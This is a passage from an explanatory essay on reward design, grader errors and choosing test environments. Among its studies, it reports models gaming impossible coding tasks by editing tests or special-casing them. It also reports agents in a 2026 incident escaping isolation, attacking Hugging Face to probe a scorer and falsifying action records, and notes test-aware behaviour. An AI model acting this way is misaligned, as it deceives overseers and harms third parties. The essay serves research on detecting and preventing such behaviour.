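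The ordinary labels did lead to better criteria, which required the grader to credit only information from the appointment. However, these criteria only capped or reduced the score for invented vital signs, while the criteria based on envelope samples set it to zero. The penalties based on ordinary labels therefore seem to have been too weak, at least for vital signs.

Each version had only three runs, and the 95% interval for the 19.8% figure is 4.7% to 42.2%. An earlier single run with older models had a similar result. With ordinary labels, 17.4% of notes contained three or more invented measurements, compared with 0.2% with envelope labels. No physician rated the notes in either experiment.

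A simpler method, labelling unfiltered samples from the model trained on the uncorrected grader, worked just as well here. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes contained three or more inventions with this method, compared with 4 with envelope sampling and 29 with ordinary labels. Of the 24 notes that the simpler method and envelope sampling each selected, 17 were the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence for looking at outputs that become common when a model is trained on the faulty grader, but not for the envelope's extra weighting.

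### Agreement with a mistaken user

The second experiment concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Qwen3.8-27B answered 58 trivia questions by choosing between the correct answer and a wrong one the user had suggested. The researchers told the grader to reward agreement, so they knew exactly what was wrong with it. They calculated the effect of training from the formula with β = 4.

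The untrained model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and training on the uncorrected grader raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still 33.5% after 256 ordinary labels, but fell to 2.1% after 256 envelope labels. Seeing both answers to every question took about 450 envelope draws on average, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary ones. Unfiltered samples from the model trained on the faulty grader gave results between these, with 4.8% errors after 256 labels and about 1,055 draws to see every answer.

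Each question has only two answers, so a designer could label all 116 directly instead of sampling. The experiment is still a useful test of the theory, because ordinary samples missed the errors about as badly as the theorem predicts.

### When the weighting matters, and when labels run out

The extra weighting helped most in simulations where the grader overrated four bad outputs by 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. A model trained on this grader produced almost only the one overrated by 8, so labelling the model's outputs corrected that error and left the other three. Regret was about 4.0 without labels. It stayed above 3.4 with 64 labels on the model's outputs, but fell below 0.2 with 64 envelope labels. Retraining the model and labelling its new outputs would probably expose the other errors one at a time, but each round would require another training run.

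Envelope sampling can also waste labels on harmless rare outputs, because it can't distinguish them from harmful ones before someone labels them. In a simulation with 13 good outputs and 4 equally overrated bad ones, 16 envelope labels did no better than 16 ordinary ones, but 64 envelope labels removed at least 3.0 of the 3.3 units of regret. With only one good output, 32 or fewer envelope labels were enough to remove more than 90% of the regret.

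Nearly all of a real model's rare outputs are probably harmless, so correcting a grader one output at a time would be hopeless. Eight notes were enough in the clinical experiment because the model that rewrote the criteria turned a few examples into general rules. The theorem about the number of labels does not cover this kind of generalisation.

The regret guarantee for envelope sampling also assumes that the true reward and the corrected grader both lie near the original grader, within limits set by M and S. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually impossible to verify this, but if all the scores have fixed ranges, wide enough limits ensure that it holds. In the clinical experiment, scores ran from 0 to 1, so the difference between two scoring rules could vary by at most 2, and M = 1 with S of at least 2 covered every possibility. The limits for the trivia questions were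 also wide enough. If the true reward had no fixed range, a designer would have to guess the limits, and the guarantee would not apply if they were too narrow.

The formula for the effect of training departed further from reality in the clinical experiment. The researchers trained the model on 32 pairs of notes, using the grader's preference within each pair, and such a short run may not produce the result the formula predicts.

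### Tasks that no correct solution can pass

Labelling outputs requires someone to decide whether each high score was deserved. A designer can avoid this by building tasks that no correct solution can pass, so any high score is a grading error. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this for programming tasks by making the tests contradict the written description.

The tests were changed in two ways. A one-off change alters the expected result of a single test, so a test that should expect 4 now expects 5. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different result, so no program that behaves consistently can pass both. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in software projects, and LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

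Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that both the original correct fix and the unrepaired program failed the new tests, and discarded 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench had no standard solutions to check against. The researchers kept 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in both versions.

The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On LiveCodeBench it passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks and about 1% of the conflicting ones. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that checked for the tested case and treated it differently.

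An impossible task can distinguish between two rewards, one for passing the tests and one for following the description. On an ordinary programming task, the same solution earns both rewards, so a pass doesn't show which of them better explains the model's behaviour. But the researchers planted the errors in the impossible tasks themselves, so the pass rate measures how readily a model exploits a faulty test and doesn't show which tests in the original collection are faulty.

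A pass on a one-off task is also slightly weaker evidence, because a vague description might allow more than one result. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, almost no model passed, and most of the passes came from solutions general enough to handle unexpected tests. Hiding the tests also reduced success on ordinary tasks. Letting the model stop and ask for human help had less of a downside, and reduced GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%.

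Looser instructions also raised GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 1% to as much as 92%, without significantly affecting its performance on the original tasks. A low pass rate may therefore not carry over to training tasks with different instructions. A model that recognises an impossible task as a test may also behave better on it than elsewhere.

Researchers can also use passing solutions to impossible tasks to test another kind of grader, a language model that monitors for cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. Some of the solutions they missed came with plausible explanations, such as that the code kept the program compatible with older versions.

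More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts at impossible coding tasks, and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, although it had rejected the shortcut all 200 times when the researchers described dilemmas and asked what it would do. A designer therefore can't rely on asking a model how it would behave instead of testing it.

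### Checking real test suites before training

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for errors that nobody had planted in the tests of 49 SWE-bench tasks by having a language model try to write software changes that passed the tests without fixing the fault. Rajan then ran each passing change and the correct fix on the same further inputs and looked for differences.

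Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the attacker, found a change that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on 22.4% of the tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Both attackers could see part of the correct fix, and without it the stronger one succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks. The rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker, and a model that later trains on a test suite may exploit errors that today's attacker missed.

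A fault can have several valid fixes, so not every difference is an error. Counting only differences on inputs that the fault's description mentions lowers the two attackers' rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The comparison with the correct fix was still necessary, because on three of the 14 tasks whose tests Claude Sonnet 4 passed, its only passing changes were the correct fix itself.

Errors like these had already reached training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests, taken from a public collection that developers had used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on an input the description covered, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong. In a second public collection, 5.4% were judged wrong. All the reviewers were language models from the same family, and no human checked their verdicts.

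Rajan also tested graders of scientific results without an attacker, by corrupting correct answers with changes such as rescaling values, shuffling rows and deleting data. A high score for a corrupted answer proves the grader wrong, much like a pass on an impossible task, but here the grader's error is accidental. Of 40 graders, 5 accepted clearly wrong answers, and the attacks had found none of these errors. Attackers look for shortcuts and may not recognize an overly loose tolerance as one.

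Repairing a test suite to reject wrong solutions can also make it reject correct ones. When a language model wrote new tests for this purpose, 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix. In one trial, a judging model classified 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs. A designer who accepted these repairs would have trained the next model to avoid correct solutions.

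One round of repair is rarely enough. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks could be exploited, often in several unrelated ways. Because blocking one exploit leaves the others available, they had one model attack a grader, a second repair it and a third confirm that honest solutions still passed, and then repeated the cycle.

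*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a method that uses a weaker model to prepare graders for stronger models. The weaker attacker can read the grader's code, which partly makes up for its lower ability. The grader also runs in a separate workspace that the model under test cannot change. The table gives results on 102 command-line tasks for Claude Opus 5, which was not used in the repairs.

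| Grader | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks, grader's code hidden | Successful attacks, grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separate workspace and repeated repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

When the attacker couldn't see the grader's code, moving the grader to a separate workspace prevented more attacks than repairing it did. The move hardly helped when the attacker could read the code, and even the repaired graders failed against most of those attacks. During training, a model usually can't see the grader's code, but it may still find some of the same errors because it makes a very large number of attempts and learns from the rewards.

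*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning. Its developers audited the training environments before the run, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during it. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, such as problems with no description, and others closed leaks that gave away the answer. They found many of the problems by inspecting what the system did as it became better at earning reward.

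## Failures nobody anticipated

Like the audits of Avalon-M1's training environments, choosing tests by information gain or expected regret can miss errors. A program can select only from environments someone has supplied and compare only rewards it can represent. It also relies on the designer to judge behaviour correctly and on the agent to behave the same way in tests as in deployment. If any of these assumptions fails, the program's uncertainty can be low while regret in deployment is high.

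### Situations missing from the development set

According to He and Dragan, their method works best when the development set is vast and includes every scenario that can occur in deployment. Making the set vast is easier than making it complete. Their driving task has 274,000 development environments, but these differ only in where the other cars and the traffic cones start, so none includes a driver who brakes suddenly. No search of this set could reveal whether the reward makes the autonomous car leave enough room for such a driver.

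He and Dragan suggest several sources of test environments, including recordings, such as several million miles of driving. Recordings can include events no engineer would have thought of, but they may miss rare ones. An event that happens on average once every ten million miles has a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of not appearing in five million miles of recordings.

A simulator with adjustable settings can produce rare combinations as often as a tester likes, but only of things its settings cover. A flight-booking simulator that varies prices, stops and departure times will never offer a flight from a distant airport unless someone adds a setting for airports. A generative model learns from data to produce new environments, so people don't have to list the settings by hand, but it has few examples to learn from when an event is rare in the data.

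Combining these sources is probably best. A tester could take a recorded case of sudden braking and generate hundreds of versions with different speeds and gaps. But He and Dragan call obtaining realistic distributions of environments an open problem, and they assume the simulator is accurate.

Designers can also be wrong about which actions an environment makes available to the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that it meant to isolate from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Tests that successfully isolated the agents could not have shown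 what they would do together.

After an incident like this, testers can add shared communication channels to their development environments. This may prevent a repeat, but it doesn't help the first victim, and it covers only one of the ways agents might leave the environment their designers had in mind. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

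### A feature missing from the reward

Adding environments doesn't help if the reward can't represent what matters in them. Suppose the ticket designer's development set does include flights from a distant airport. The traveller's true night penalty is 3, and she loses another 4 by travelling to that airport, but the reward has no feature for airports. The program offers her a choice between two nonstop flights.

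| Flight | True loss | Program's calculation if the night penalty is 0 | If it is 3 | If it is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6, night, nearby airport | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| $8, day, distant airport | 8 + 4 = 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The traveller prefers the night flight. Of the three candidates, only a night penalty of 0 explains this choice, so if the program assumes a perfect designer, it assigns probability 1 to her not minding night flights. The entropy of its distribution over the candidates falls from 1.585 bits to 0, more than the expected 0.918 bits, so the question scores very well by the program's own measure.

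The program will now buy her a night flight whenever it is cheaper. If both flights leave from the nearby airport, she loses 9 on the $6 night flight but would have lost only 8 on the other, so her regret is 1. If the night flight is only ten cents cheaper, her regret rises to 2.90.

Assuming that the designer is noisy only delays the error. With a reliability of β = 1, one such answer raises the probability of a zero penalty from 33% to 83%, and three identical answers raise it to 99%. The designer is unlikely to correct this by accident, because she has a strong reason to avoid the distant airport. In the designer model, each time the program queries her, she has a 91% chance of writing a reward that leads to buying the night flight.

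Neither selection criterion would uncover the mistake. Once the program is certain, no answer can change its belief, so the information gain is zero in every environment. Expected regret is also zero everywhere, because only one candidate remains. A choice between the same two fares from the nearby airport would contradict the belief immediately, but both criteria score that environment zero, the same as every other.

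Mindermann and colleagues observed the same combination of confidence and error in a larger simulation, where the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of weights on products of features. A quadratic reward can, for example, make a stop worse at night than by day. A linear reward can't, because it adds separate weighted terms for the number of stops and for flying at night. When the program assumed the true reward was linear, its belief reached low entropy, but regret in test environments was high.

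When the hypothesis space included quadratic rewards, asking the designer to set the values of well-chosen weights worked well, even though she could answer only with linear rewards. So the designer doesn't need to be able to write the true reward, as long as the program can consider it.

A reasonable-looking choice of features can exclude the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect their method to perform poorly if the robot in Lavaland represents each terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. In their illustrations, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so with pure colours, a reward that is a weighted sum of the colour values must give the target the value of lava plus the value of grass. If lava and grass both have negative values, the target's value must be lower than either.

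More measurements make this kind of failure less likely. With 50 raw numbers for each cell, the robot could avoid lava because some of the candidate rewards implicitly penalised the numbers that lava produced. But with 50 weights, the robot has more to learn from the designer, and a wrong reward can more easily fit her answers.

### Adding the missing feature

If the designer realises that airports matter, she can add a feature for them. Suppose the penalty for the distant airport could be 0 or 4. Combined with the three night penalties, that makes six candidates. The table shows the best flight under each candidate. In the second and third choices, both flights leave from the nearby airport.

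| Night penalty | Airport penalty | $6 night or $8 day from the distant airport | $6 night or $8 day | $6 night or $10 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Night | Night | Night |
| 0 | 4 | Night | Night | Night |
| 3 | 0 | Day | Day | Night |
| 3 | 4 | Night | Day | Night |
| 6 | 0 | Day | Day | Day |
| 6 | 4 | Equal | Day | Day |

The program recalculates its belief using the answer it already has. The traveller's choice of the night flight no longer proves that the night penalty is 0, since a night penalty of 3 and an airport penalty of 4 would also explain it. The second choice now has a positive information gain. She picks the day flight there and the night flight in the third choice, and only the true penalties, 3 for the night and 4 for the airport, fit all three answers.

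To reuse old answers, the program has to calculate the new feature for the behaviour in every earlier environment. He and Dragan can do this because their simulator contains the complete environments. A designer who had saved only prices and departure times would have to ask the first question again. Full records of each test are therefore worth keeping, including details that seem irrelevant at the time.

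This works very well when the designer knows which feature is missing. But the program was certain of the wrong answer before she added the feature, so its belief gave her no sign that it was missing.

### Noticing that no candidate fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to detect a missing feature. In its example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm downwards because she wants it to carry a cup close to the table, but the robot's reward has no feature for the distance to the table. Most methods would treat the pushes as evidence about the features the reward does have, because they choose among candidate rewards without checking whether any of them is right.

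Bobu and colleagues estimate β, the person's reliability, together with the reward weights instead of assuming a fixed value. The person appears reliable if some candidate reward function explains her behaviour well. If she appears unreliable under every candidate, the hypothesis space probably lacks something she cares about.

For physical pushes, they use a quick estimate:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

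Here u is the push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on the person's effort. In one test, the reward included distance to the table as a feature, but the person was trying to keep a mug upright. Her pushes changed the distance only as a side effect and took much more effort than that change required, so the estimated reliability was low.

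A robot that assumed all corrections were equally reliable learned a false preference about the distance to the table, and its movements became unsteady. The new method scales each weight change by the probability that the known features explain the push. A robot using it learned much less from these misleading corrections, but still couldn't learn to keep the mug upright.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong reward can sometimes explain a person's behaviour quite well. In the distant-airport example, a night penalty of 0 fits the traveller's first answer perfectly, so she would appear reliable. The problem appears only when the program also offers the same two fares from the nearby airport and she picks the day flight, because no candidate fits both answers. The best remaining explanation is a night penalty of 0 and a β of about 0.35, which would mean that the designer picks the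 wrong flight half the time when $2 is at stake.

Repeating the questions would help distinguish a missing feature from carelessness. A careless designer sometimes changes her answer in the same environment, while a missing feature can make her answers consistent within each environment but contradictory between them. If the traveller's mistakes are independent, the probability that she gives the same contradictory pair of answers five times is at most 1 in 1,024 under any candidate and any β. Bobu and colleagues also conclude that a robot needs a lot of varied input to detect these problems, especially when its hypothesis space is large enough to explain almost any single answer.

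In *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that a program that maximises information gain may never collect varied input. Their work is about scientific discovery, but the same problem arises when choosing test environments. In one example, a model has one unknown quantity, θ, and there are two possible experiments. According to the model, the first measures θ with some noise, and the second gives zero with the same noise. In reality, the second experiment's average result is not zero.

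The program can learn about θ only from the first experiment. Each run gains ½ log(1 + v/σ²) of information, where v is the remaining variance of θ and σ² is the variance of the noise. This gain shrinks as v falls but never reaches zero, while the gain from the second experiment is always zero. The program therefore repeats the first experiment forever and never runs the second, whose result would prove the model wrong.

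Ma and colleagues' own method proposes a possible change to the model together with an experiment to test it. The experiment scores highly if the current model would struggle to explain the results that the change predicts. A single set of parameters has to explain all the experiments together. In a simple case with two experiments, the score is

J(w) = 2w(1 − w)

where w is the share of observations from the first experiment. If all the observations come from one experiment, the score is zero because the model can adjust its parameter to fit them. The score is highest with an even split. Similarly, some night penalty fits each of the traveller's two answers, but none fits both.

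The program changes the model only when an alternative has predicted the results far better than the best-fitting version of the current model. At the first stage, the alternative must make the observed results 40 times as likely. Ma and colleagues prove that this rule limits the chance of ever rejecting a correct model to 5%.

In tests on 400 simulated systems, with up to 32 experiments on each, the method recovered the exact missing mechanism in 89.5% of them, compared with 57.75% for a method that chose experiments where the current candidates disagreed. When the parameters were allowed to change from one experiment to the next during scoring, the success rate fell to 70.5%. Another test used 200 systems with mechanisms that the program could not express. In 88% of these, it correctly reported that its library of possible changes was insufficient, and in 5.5% it accepted a wrong model.

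These results are impressive, but each experiment provided 64 fairly precise measurements. The experts in He and Dragan's study wrote only four rewards, one per round, which would give a program far less evidence of a poor fit. Even if the program detects that a feature is missing, someone may still have to work out what it is, such as the traveller's dislike of a particular airport.

Ma and colleagues also reserve part of their selection rule for exploring the whole range of experiments. A reward designer could do the same by choosing a few tests at random, without regard to the program's belief. In the flight example, random tests would eventually include a day flight from the nearby airport, which information gain did not favor.

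Statisticians have also tried to make the choice of experiments less sensitive to errors in the model. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) warns that updating a belief with a wrong model can make the belief biased or unreliable. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes experiments that appear informative under the assumed model but teach much less in reality. It proposes choosing the experiment that would still be the most informative if an adversary distorted the results by up to a fixed amount.

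*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) instead changes how the program learns from results, replacing the usual probabilities with a loss function. This worked about as well as the standard method when the model was right and tended to work better when the model was wrong. Both approaches could help when a program has somewhat misjudged the designer's reliability, but neither would add a feature for airports to the reward.

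### Designers who misjudge what they see

A program can choose the right environment and still get the wrong answer from the designer. Suppose the booking screen shows the price and departure time but not the airport. The traveller would approve the $8 day flight from the distant airport, expecting to lose 8. She would actually lose 12, when she could have lost 9 on the night flight. The program would correctly infer from her answer that she dislikes night flights, but it would keep sending her to the distant airport.

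Designers can also misjudge a reward when nothing is hidden. In the food-and-water task that Booth and colleagues gave to experts, one participant submitted a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. This reward worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners. When they were as far apart as possible, the policy that earned the most reward was to stay hungry beside the water.

The distance matters because the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and can't eat while thirsty. After walking 3 steps, it has a 73% chance of still being able to eat. After 9 steps, the chance is 39%, so it can do better by collecting 0.5 per step at the water. The same participant had explained during the session that a positive reward for this state was a mistake.

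Choosing the layout would have made the error easier to find. Each time a participant trained an agent, the program picked one of 12 layouts at random, 4 of which had food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained four agents therefore had about a 20% chance of never seeing an opposite-corner layout. Booth and colleagues consider their results another reason to develop debugging tools like He and Dragan's.

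The participants also abandoned good rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had already tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm. One participant had tried a reward that kept an agent fed for an average of 138,092 of a million training steps, but submitted one that kept it fed for an average of 1,031.

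For this comparison, Booth and colleagues replaced the participants' own algorithms and settings with standard ones. Some of the submitted rewards may have worked well with the participants' original settings. The participants had overfit their rewards by tuning them to one training setup without checking whether they would work with another.

As a precaution, the designer can keep every reward she tries and compare them all at the end on environments reserved for this. With about four rewards per person, as in this study, that would take little extra work.

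It also helps to have people judge behaviour instead of numbers. A designer who watches an agent drink water for 200 steps will probably notice the problem, even if the four numbers that caused it looked sensible. Mindermann and colleagues only asked questions that the designer could answer by looking at the trajectories that the rewards produce, because they believe people are much better at evaluating behaviour than at designing rewards. They had not yet tested this with real users.

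A second person who reviews the answers can catch slips and details that the first person missed. They are less likely to catch errors that come from common habits, such as the experts' tendency to rate each situation on its own, because they may well share those habits.

### When the tested agent differs from the deployed one

A designer judges the behaviour she sees, but another agent may behave differently with the same reward. Booth and colleagues trained agents on the same rewards with different learning algorithms. With one reward, agents trained with DDQN stayed fed for an average of 232,055 steps, while those trained with A2C averaged only 107. They had picked this reward because the gap was so large. In 30 further runs the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

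The researchers also ranked 107 rewards by how well agents performed with each of four algorithms. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between −0.08 and 0.25 for every pair of algorithms. All these scores cover all of training, so a low score may mean that an agent learned slowly, not that it would have ended up with the wrong behaviour. Even so, a designer who tests a reward with one algorithm has little reason to expect the same results from another.

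Testing with a weaker agent can make a faulty reward look safe. A booking program that compares ten flights might never find the one that scores highest only because the reward lacks a penalty, while a later version that compares thousands would buy it every time. In Rajan's 2026 audit of coding tests, the stronger model passed the tests without matching the correct fix on more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one.

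Designers should therefore repeat their tests whenever they change the agent. This doesn't have to take much of their time, since a program can rerun the saved environments and show them only those where the behaviour has changed. The program should also search for new environments, because a stronger agent may exploit errors in the reward function that made no difference to the old agent.

A trained agent might also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. This is a concern for language models, which can often infer from a task's wording or setting that someone is evaluating them. The problem doesn't arise for He and Dragan's simulated car, whose planner optimises the reward in whatever environment it gets.

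The agents in the July 2026 incident knew that a scorer would evaluate them, wrongly believed that it would check how they had reached their answers, and researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. This figure doesn't measure how often agents behave better during tests. But a designer who relies on such records could approve behaviour that never happened and so give the program a misleading answer.

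An agent may find test environments chosen for their information gain particularly easy to recognise, because situations in which plausible rewards disagree can look unlike its ordinary work. Testers could make these environments less conspicuous by adapting recorded tasks instead of inventing new ones, and could store the records where the agent can't change them. They could also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar situations after deployment. A clear difference would be a warning sign, but finding none would not rule out different behaviour in rarer situations.

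### Learning after deployment

Risk-averse batch active inverse reward design offers a fallback for errors that testing has missed. As the agent encounters new batches of environments, it keeps using the designer's answers to update its belief about the reward function, and it plans cautiously wherever the remaining candidate reward functions disagree.

The method's developer tested it on simulated 12 × 12 grids. In one experiment, each new batch introduced features absent from all the earlier ones, much as a robot might encounter lava for the first time. The program needed about 40 belief updates in total to learn the reward, similar to the number it needed when all the features were present from the start. The cautious planner's routes had about half as much variance in reward across the candidates as an ordinary planner's routes.

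This approach is a promising way to handle gaps in the development set, because the agent can learn from situations that nobody tested. But the hypothesis space already had a weight for every new feature. The approach would not help the traveller whose program has no feature for airports. Every candidate in that program sets her night penalty to 0, so no disagreement makes the program cautious, and it would buy the night flight without asking her. To cover this case, the agent would also have to become cautious when no candidate explains the designer's answers well, as in the method from Bobu and colleagues.

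The experiments used simulated answers, so they don't show how well the method works when a designer makes mistakes. With ten environments in each batch, it needed at most 15 to 20 answers, which is manageable but requires someone to be available. Until that person answers, the cautious planner earns less reward than an ordinary one. The method is therefore better suited to tasks where the agent can wait or reverse an action, such as reserving a ticket for a day, than to driving on a motorway, where it may have to act before anyone can answer.
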